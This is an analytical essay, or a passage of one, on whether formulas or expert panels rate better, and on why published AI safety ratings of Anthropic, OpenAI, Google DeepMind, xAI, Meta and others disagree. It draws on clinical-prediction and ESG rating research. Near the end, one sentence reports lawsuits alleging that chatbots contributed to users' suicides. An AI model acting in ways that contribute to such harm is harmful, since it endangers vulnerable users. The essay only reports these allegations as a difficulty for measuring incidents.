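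Grove and Meehl later counted 136 studies, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly better in 64, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the two were about even in the other 64. They called a result clear if the gap was at least as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. Most studies gave the experts information that the formula lacked, and none gave the formula information that the experts lacked. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full meta-analysis of this research that Grove, Zald and colleagues published in 2000, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

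So formulas are often modestly more accurate than experts, and often no more accurate. When the two are equally accurate, there is still some reason to prefer the formula, because it is usually cheaper and anyone can repeat the calculation.

The advantage is larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined results from 25 samples of workers and students. The figures below are correlations between the predictions and later outcomes.

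| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Academic grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 |

A formula can look better than it is if researchers test it on the same people they used to choose its weights. Under the strictest correction for this, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts never did better than the formulas.

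Kuncel and colleagues think inconsistency causes much of the experts' loss in accuracy. An expert may give a lot of weight to past achievements for one applicant and much less for the next. Research on such shifts finds that they add little or no accuracy, although they could in principle reflect real insight into the applicants.

One way to test expert judgement is to work out the weights that an expert seems to use on average, apply them rigidly to every case, and compare the results with the expert's own judgements. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), reports that these imitations beat 26 of 29 psychologists who were diagnosing patients from personality tests. Imitations also beat most of the bank loan officers they were based on at judging whether firms were solvent or heading for bankruptcy, but only after a second researcher rescaled some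 skewed financial ratios. Before that, the loan officers were right about 74% of firms and their imitations about 72%.

### Why equal weights work so well

Dawes also makes a more surprising claim, that the weights in a formula often don't need to be good. His example is admission to graduate school in psychology at the University of Oregon. He combined applicants' test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous university, and compared the result with the ratings that teachers later gave the students. The correlation was 0.38 with weights calculated from past data and 0.48 with equal weights. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the teachers' ratings.

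The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so it is very imprecise. The standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the 0.48 for equal weights. The larger reviews are much better evidence against unaided judgement than this famous example.

In a talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes reviewed cases where even randomly chosen weights beat the experts, as long as favourable indicators raised the score and unfavourable ones lowered it.

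The mathematics makes this less strange. Take n indicators with the same spread, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. If the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the correlation between the weighted total and an equally weighted total is

r = √{ [(1 − ρ)/n + ρ] / [(1 − ρ)Σwᵢ² + ρ] }

With three indicators weighted ½, ¼ and ¼, the correlation (r) between the weighted total and an equally weighted total is 0.98 if the correlation between each pair of indicators (ρ) is 0.5, and 0.94 if ρ is 0. When good candidates tend to do well on everything, almost any sensible weights give nearly the same totals. If ρ is −0.3, so that doing well on one indicator tends to go with doing badly on the others, r falls to 0.84 and the choice of weights matters more.

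Safety frameworks seem to be closer to the first case. If governance's share of SaferAI's total rose from 25% to 40% and the other three dimensions fell to 20% each, the new totals would correlate at 0.99 with the originals. Three pairs of neighbours would swap places (Google DeepMind and Microsoft, xAI and NVIDIA, Magic and Naver), and no other company would change rank.

Those swaps limit the argument for equal weights. Homer and colleagues rescored an examination for final-year medical students using a simpler scheme, in which every item counted equally and graded items became pass or fail. Only 3% of students got a different result, but Homer and colleagues estimate that this was about 30% of the students near the pass mark. The original scheme was also slightly more reliable. A change in weights that hardly affects a correlation can still change whether a particular student passes, or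 which of two similar developers a newspaper ranks first.

Researchers on Meehl's side of the debate don't consider equal weights ideal either. In the 136 studies, unweighted sums seemed to do worse than formulas with carefully fitted weights. Dawes recommends equal weights mainly when there are too few cases to fit weights or when nobody can measure the outcome.

### How the two sets of findings fit together

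The medical research gives some support to expert impressions over checklists, while the psychological research favours formulas over expert impressions. These findings are compatible because they concern different steps in making a judgement. Dawes argues that experts are much better at choosing what to look for and recognising it than at combining what they find, which they do inconsistently.

He illustrates this with a study of 193 patients who had died of Hodgkin's disease. Expert doctors coded several features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. These ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients had lived. A formula based on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival, so the doctors had recorded useful information that their overall ratings didn't reflect. The formula had an advantage, however, because researchers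 could fit its weights to the survival times.

The inputs to a formula can be subjective. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia that used a 30-item scale. Some items were fairly factual, such as how long the illness had lasted, but others were highly interpretive judgements about the patient's character. The researcher set the weights using earlier studies and his own judgement. The scale correctly predicted which of five outcomes would follow for about 81% of the 343 patients, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. The staff may have had an unfair advantage, because they also helped judge how the treatment had turned out.

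Many of the global ratings that did well in medicine work in the same way. In the veterinary study, the examiner used judgement to grade six to eight aspects of each performance on a five-point scale, and the score was the sum of those grades. These results support expert grading of separate aspects much more than they support a single overall impression. The single global ratings in the trial of 96 students are better evidence for overall impressions, but they did only as well as the checklists.

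A rating of AI developers could follow this pattern by asking experts to grade narrow questions, such as whether a danger threshold is strict enough, and combining the grades with weights that everyone agreed on beforehand. SaferAI already does something similar, using its own researchers as graders.

### What carries over to AI developers

The small number of developers is a good reason to avoid fitted weights. Dawes says fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal ones. The AI Safety Index has six domains, so it would need at least 90 to 120 developers, but the 2026 edition has nine. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that experts set the weights when cases are scarce, preferably by averaging the views of several people.

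Written evidence also helps because a rater's overall grade and a formula can use exactly the same documents, which is the comparison Meehl wanted. Different people can grade the same document months apart, some with a checklist and some without, as in the trial of 96 students. Hiding developers' names would be harder than hiding a doctor's, because a framework often reveals who wrote it.

The expert penalty is probably a smaller danger for AI developers than it was for the family physicians. The best safety framework scored 34% against SaferAI's criteria, so developers seem to be closer to the stage at which checklists tracked the residents' progress. Outsiders also can't easily tell a justified short cut from neglect. An examiner can see that a doctor who skipped ten questions still reached the right diagnosis, but someone reading a framework sees only that a step is missing. Still, a developer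 whose models are too weak to be dangerous could lose points for leaving out safeguards it doesn't yet need.

The biggest difference from medicine and hiring is that AI safety raters have no accepted ranking of developers to compare their scores with. Medical researchers can compare scores on a form with years of training, and employers can see how well the people they hired do the job. The outcome that most worries safety raters, a catastrophe, may never happen or may happen only once. The evidence that formulas beat experts comes from situations where someone could eventually check the answer. It seems reasonable to expect experts to be just as inconsistent without feedback, but this is an inference from other fields.

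Formulas also depend on knowing whether a higher value on each measure is better or worse. Higher test scores usually mean a better student, but a developer that makes more commitments isn't always more careful. The developer also writes much of the evidence and can tailor it to a published formula, which a patient can't do with biopsy results.

People who run expert panels may object that findings about parole and hiring don't apply to their work. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) reports that the US National Institutes of Health similarly refused to switch from holistic ratings of research proposals to grading separate aspects, because no one had compared the two methods on scientific material.

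For AI safety, researchers could create the missing ranking themselves. They could take a real framework and produce progressively worse versions, for example by removing the outside audit from the first, also raising the danger threshold in the second, and also making the pause optional in the third. Most people would accept that each version is worse than the one before. One group of experts could give each version an overall grade, a second could grade separate questions for a formula to combine, and a third could fill in a yes/no checklist. The results would show which method gives lower scores as a framework gets worse, though not which developers are safest.

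## Why ratings of the same developers disagree

AI safety raters have no accepted ranking to check their scores against, but they can compare scores with one another. Researchers in finance have done this with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which investors buy to learn how well companies handle matters such as pollution, working conditions and board oversight. Outsiders produce both kinds of rating and rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

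*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings. One agency could place a company in its top tenth while another placed it below average. Krippendorff's alpha for all six agencies was 0.55, well below the 0.667 minimum.

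### Scope, measurement and weight

Two ratings of the same company can differ because the raters cover different topics (scope), score the same topic differently (measurement), or count the same topics differently in the total (weight). Suppose two raters score an AI developer from 0 to 10.

| | Rater 1: score | Rater 1: weight | Rater 2: score | Rater 2: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.3 |
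| Security | 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure | 9 | 0.3 | – | – |
| Lobbying | – | – | 2 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **7.5** | | **4.2** | |

The totals differ by 3.3. Disclosure adds 2.7 to the first total and lobbying adds 0.4 to the second, so scope accounts for 2.3 of the difference. If both raters used the same weights on the topics they share, say the averages of 0.4 for testing and 0.35 for security, their scores on those topics would differ by (8 − 6) × 0.4 = 0.8, which is the part due to measurement. The remaining 0.2 comes from the raters' different weights.

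Berg and colleagues did this for real ratings. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 shared categories, such as water and product safety, and gave any indicator that only one agency used a category of its own. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's published ratings from its category scores. The reconstructed ratings captured between 79% and 99% of the variation in the real ones. With these, the researchers could split the difference between two agencies' ratings of each company into three parts. Each source's share of the disagreement is

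share = Cov(part due to that source, total difference) / Var(total difference)

where both quantities are taken across all 924 companies. The three shares add up to 1, and a share can be negative if one source tends to offset the others.

On average, measurement caused 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight only 6%. Under an alternative method, scope mattered as much as measurement, and weight still mattered little. The split between scope and measurement also depends on how broad the categories are. With a coarser set of 26 categories, measurement's share rose to 60%. Matching only identical indicators would have left the agencies with no indicators in common, and scope would have explained all of the disagreement.

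The agencies disagreed even about facts that anyone can look up. Their scores for whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, scores from two of the agencies were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

Some of the measurement disagreement followed a pattern in which an agency that gave a company a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in the others too. This rater effect, a form of the halo effect, explained about 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. Berg and colleagues suggest that it may arise because agencies assign analysts to companies rather than topics, so an analyst's general opinion of a company affects every score.

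S&P Global, one of the six agencies, also described a more mechanical cause. Some raters won't give a good score on an indicator if the company left the matching survey question blank. A company that ignores surveys then looks bad on everything, even if no analyst has a low opinion of it.

### Four ratings of five developers

The AI Safety Index, AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the Transparency Index have five developers in common. The table uses editions with evidence from mid or late 2025. The Transparency Index rates Google as a whole. Ranks among the five are in brackets.

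| Developer | AI Safety Index, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | SaferAI, late 2025 | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (1) | 27% (1) | 34% (1) | 46 (1) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (2) | 17% (3) | 33% (2) | 35 (3) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (3) | 21% (2) | 20% (4) | 41 (2) |
| xAI | 1.23 (4) | 3% (5) | 16% (5) | 14 (5) |
| Meta | 1.06 (5) | 5% (4) | 21% (3) | 31 (4) |

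The AI Safety Index used evidence up to June 24, 2025, less than three weeks before the AI Lab Watch scores. Its December 2025 edition is closer in time to the last two columns, but it ranked the five developers in the same order (Fortune, 2025). The July 2026 edition would have been a poor match because Meta had overtaken xAI by then.

The four ratings use different scales, so it is easier to compare their rankings than their scores. Spearman's rank correlation does this with

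ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of developers and d is the difference between a developer's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For the AI Safety Index and SaferAI:

| Developer | AI Safety Index rank | SaferAI rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
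| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. SaferAI's correlation with each of the other two ratings is also 0.70. AI Lab Watch and the Transparency Index rank the five developers identically, and the AI Safety Index has a correlation of 0.80 with both.

### How little five developers can establish

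Correlations this high can arise by chance when only five developers are ranked. There are 120 ways to rank five developers, and 14 of them have a correlation of 0.70 or more with any given ranking. Two people ranking at random would therefore reach 0.70 about 12% of the time and 0.80 about 7% of the time.

The result is also fragile. If SaferAI had ranked Google DeepMind one place above Meta, which would have required a score change of less than one percentage point, its correlation with the AI Safety Index would have been 0.90. Without Anthropic, which ranks first in both, the correlation would have been 0.40.

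Even the perfect match between AI Lab Watch and the Transparency Index is weak evidence that they measure the same thing. It is the closest match in six comparisons, and the Transparency Index is about disclosure in general. Its 17 indicators for risks, mitigations and monitoring are the closest to AI Lab Watch's subject. On those indicators alone, OpenAI comes first and Anthropic second, and the correlation with AI Lab Watch falls from 1.00 to 0.70.

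Including more developers helps a little. The December 2025 AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index share seven developers, with a correlation of 0.71. Random rankings would produce a correlation at least that high slightly less than one time in twenty. SaferAI and the Transparency Index share six developers, with a correlation of 0.54.

Anthropic leads the other four developers in every rating, which is the most consistent result. Four independent raters choosing at random would all put the same developer first only once in 125 tries, but these raters aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute printed SaferAI's scores in the grading sheets for its July 2025 edition and also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. A mistake in either source could therefore have affected two ratings.

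### Applying the three sources to AI ratings

Differences in scope explain the most visible disagreement, over Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta ahead, 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind ahead, 21% to 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they score only written commitments, whereas other raters also count things like safety research and model cards.

The AI Safety Index makes it possible to test this explanation because it grades safety frameworks as a separate domain. In July 2025, Google DeepMind led Meta by 0.70 overall, but both got a D+ for their frameworks. Since a D+ covers averages from 1.3 to just under 1.7, that domain can have contributed at most 0.07 to the lead. Almost all of the lead came from topics that SaferAI doesn't rate, above all information sharing, where Google DeepMind got a B and Meta a D. So Stelling and colleagues are right about the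 overall scores.

Measurement seems to cause less disagreement between ratings of AI developers than between ESG ratings, at least on the important topic of risk assessment. AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index both scored it in mid-2025, with six developers in common.

| Developer | AI Lab Watch: risk assessment | AI Safety Index: risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 2.2 |
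| Google DeepMind | 29% | 1.8 |
| Meta | 1% | 1.0 |
| xAI | 1% | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0 |

The ordinary correlation between the two columns is 0.94, compared with an average of 0.36 between the agencies' scores for water in the ESG study. But agreement was easier here because three of the developers had done substantial testing and the other three had published almost nothing. Two raters could reach a correlation of 0.94 on these developers while disagreeing about the quality of every test.

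The raters agree much less about openness. AI Lab Watch gave xAI 28% for sharing information about risks, not far behind OpenAI's 32%, and the July 2025 AI Safety Index gave xAI a C+ for information sharing. But the Transparency Index gave xAI none of the 17 points for risks, mitigations and monitoring. This is partly because the raters look for different things under similar headings. For example, the AI Safety Index gave credit for answering its survey, which xAI had done, and for leaders who speak publicly about extreme risks. Whether this is a difference in measurement or in scope depends on whether openness counts as one topic or several.

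AI Lab Watch ranks Google DeepMind above OpenAI, and the AI Safety Index does the reverse, because the two ratings weight their categories differently. In both, OpenAI does better on risk assessment and Google DeepMind does better on preparing for more powerful AI. But AI Lab Watch gives 41% of the total to three categories about such preparation (scheming, safety research and planning), while the AI Safety Index gives about 17% to existential safety. Based on the July 2025 letter grades, Google DeepMind would overtake OpenAI in the AI Safety Index if existential safety also counted for about 41% and the other domains shared the rest equally.

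This is compatible with the finding that weight matters little in ESG ratings. Swapping two adjacent companies in a ranking of 924 hardly changes the correlation, but swapping two adjacent developers in a ranking of five changes it noticeably, and readers care a lot about who is second.

### The same frameworks, graded twice

The safety frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index offers the best chance to compare a panel with a set of coded indicators, because its reviewers use SaferAI's indicators. In July 2025 they also saw SaferAI's percentage for each criterion. By July 2026 this had changed, and although SaferAI still provided its evidence, the Future of Life Institute left all the scoring to the reviewers.

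The second column below averages SaferAI's July 2025 scores for risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, which are printed in the reviewers' sheets. SaferAI did not calculate this average.

| Developer | SaferAI, July 2025 (three dimensions) | Panel, July 2025 | SaferAI total, late 2025 | Panel, July 2026 | Newer framework by 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 38% | C | 34% | B- | Yes |
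| OpenAI | 36% | C | 33% | C+ | No |
| Google DeepMind | 23% | D+ | 20% | C | Yes |
| Meta | 23% | D+ | 21% | C- | Yes |
| xAI | 24% | D+ | 16% | D | No |

The panel's 2025 grades follow SaferAI's percentages closely. The two developers with averages in the high thirties both got a C, and the three in the low twenties all got a D+. The reviewers may have reached the same view from the evidence, or they may have just converted the percentages into letters. The medical studies had a similar problem when one examiner filled in both forms. The 2025 grades are therefore weak evidence that experts agree with SaferAI.

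The 2026 grades are more independent, and this time the panel put Google DeepMind one step above Meta. The disagreement with SaferAI is small. The institute rounds grades down, so the real gap could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 0.6. SaferAI's gap is about 0.75 points before rounding, well within the size of its past score revisions. Both sets of results suggest that the two frameworks are of similar quality, and the results look contradictory only when compared as rankings.

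Still, the possible reasons why the panel put Google DeepMind ahead would also apply to larger gaps.

**SaferAI's reading of the texts.** Stelling and colleagues preferred Meta's framework because it commits more explicitly to working out how harm could happen and gives more detail on monitoring after release. Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The 2026 reviewers also praised Meta's "strong threat modeling", and they criticised Google DeepMind for not making clear who takes decisions. But they seem to have given Meta's main strength less weight than Stelling and colleagues did, or given more to Google DeepMind's plans for protecting its models from theft, which they praised too.

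A modest change of weights would also change the ranking in SaferAI's scores. Google DeepMind leads Meta only on risk treatment (27% to 20%), the dimension that includes security. It would overtake Meta overall if risk treatment counted for more than about 32% of the total, instead of 25%, and the other three dimensions split the rest equally.

Both companies revised their frameworks in April 2026, after SaferAI had finished scoring. Google DeepMind added material on manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company, and Meta gave more detail on loss of control. Both also weakened their positions on pausing, where Meta had far more points to lose. In July 2025, SaferAI had scored Meta 90% and Google DeepMind 10% for pausing. That difference gave Meta 2.6 points of its total, several times its later lead.

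In 2025, the reviewers graded the framework on how confident they were that it would prevent catastrophic risks, with a C for moderate confidence and a D for low confidence. SaferAI, by contrast, doesn't judge whether a commitment would work.

### Does reputation influence the reviewers?

Google DeepMind is well known for its safety research and Meta isn't, so reviewers may have read the same kind of sentence more generously when it came from Google DeepMind. This would be the rater effect that Berg and colleagues found in ESG ratings.

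Reviewers seem to look beyond the framework itself. In 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- in this domain without publishing a framework, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. The 2025 scale would have required an F. If a safety team can earn a company credit here, a long record of safety research presumably can too. A reviewer could argue that such evidence helps show whether a company will do what it has written, but counting it means the domain no longer measures only frameworks.

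But the panel gave Google DeepMind the same grade as Meta and xAI in July 2025, when its reputation was no worse. A strong reputation effect should have shown up then, unless SaferAI's printed percentages suppressed it.

The developers whose frameworks hadn't changed allow another rough check. In 2026 the panel read the same versions from OpenAI and xAI that SaferAI had scored at 33% and 16%, and gave them a C+ and a D. On a straight line between these two points, a score of 20% or 21% would correspond to a D+. Google DeepMind and Meta got higher grades, a C and a C-. Reputation can't easily explain Meta's result, but a fuller framework can. Google DeepMind also had a fuller framework, which leaves perhaps one grade step for reputation to explain. This is only suggestive, because the line is based on just two points.

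Anthropic leads in five of the Future of Life Institute's six domains in 2026. This could be a halo effect, in which a good overall impression of a company raises its score in each domain, but Anthropic's safety practices could also be better than its competitors'. Anthropic led in only four of AI Lab Watch's seven categories and two of SaferAI's four dimensions, although these scores are a year or so older.

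Raters could reduce the problem by dividing the work by topic, as SaferAI partly did, so that nobody scores a company on every topic. The Future of Life Institute could also ask its reviewers for a general opinion of each developer before they start grading. If those opinions predicted the grades for frameworks better than SaferAI's scores did, reputation would be a likely cause. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so comparing that update with the 2026 panel's grades would at least remove the difference in versions.

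### What could show which rating is right?

Credit raters agree closely partly because they all try to predict whether a borrower will default, and everyone can later see whether it did. Berg (2025), in a short article also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, argues that ESG ratings will keep diverging because they have no single measurable outcome to predict.

Researchers can sometimes use another measure, such as stock returns, as a partial check on ratings. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG scores, though noisy, contain useful information, especially about stock returns. That suggests the scores aren't arbitrary, but a company's share price can rise for reasons unrelated to how it treats its workers. The same researchers oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would entrench an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. Similarly, if AI safety raters all adopted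 SaferAI's 65 criteria, they could reach perfect agreement without learning any more about which developers are safe.

A catastrophe is far too rare to serve as the outcome for AI safety ratings. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 3% chance. After ten years, the probability that neither has had an accident is

0.99¹⁰ × 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.67

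so two times out of three, the record would be identical.

Smaller incidents are more common than major ones, but a simple count of them mostly reflects how many people use a company's products. If one developer has a billion users and 20 known incidents, and another has 50 million users and 4 incidents, the second has four times as many per user. A developer that looks for incidents and reports them will also seem worse than one that doesn't. Responsibility can be hard to establish too. Families suing OpenAI and Google allege that chatbots contributed to suicides, and courts may take years to decide.

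The AI Safety Index's total score would correlate with incidents partly because incidents are already part of the score. A fair test would have to use only the domains that don't include incidents, or compare this year's grades with next year's incidents.

Researchers can run the same tests of model behaviour on every developer's models, which removes most of the problem with reporting. But models from the same developer can perform very differently, as Google's did in Gray Swan's tracker. Developers can also train their models to do well on known tests. Safety frameworks mainly address dangers from future models, so good behaviour by today's models is only indirect evidence that a framework would work.

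The index's 2026 grades suggest that the two are only loosely connected. Across all nine developers, the rank correlation between the grades for safety frameworks and for current harms, a domain based largely on behaviour tests, is about 0.74, but most of that comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind doing well on both. Among the other six it is about 0.06. For example, xAI has a framework and got an F for current harms, while Alibaba Cloud has none and got a C-. Six developers are too few to show that frameworks make no difference, and the current harms grades also reflect incidents and military work. But these grades aren't enough to decide whether SaferAI or the panel is right about Meta.

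Whether developers keep their commitments is easier to observe, and it is closer to what a framework rating is supposed to tell people. The one good example so far is discouraging. In SaferAI's July 2025 scores, xAI's draft framework received 75% for setting numerical danger thresholds for most risks, the highest mark of the five developers. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which came out that month, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability, and xAI removed those thresholds from the final version in August. Readers who relied on the 75% would have had no warning that xAI might drop them.

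Researchers could repeat this check across many commitments. They would take the ratings from one year, count the promises each developer broke or dropped in the next, and see which rating best predicted the count. The count should cover only promises that every developer made in the same words, such as those they signed in Seoul, because developers that promise very little would otherwise have less to break. This would test how far people can rely on a developer's word, but not whether keeping the promises would be enough to prevent a disaster.
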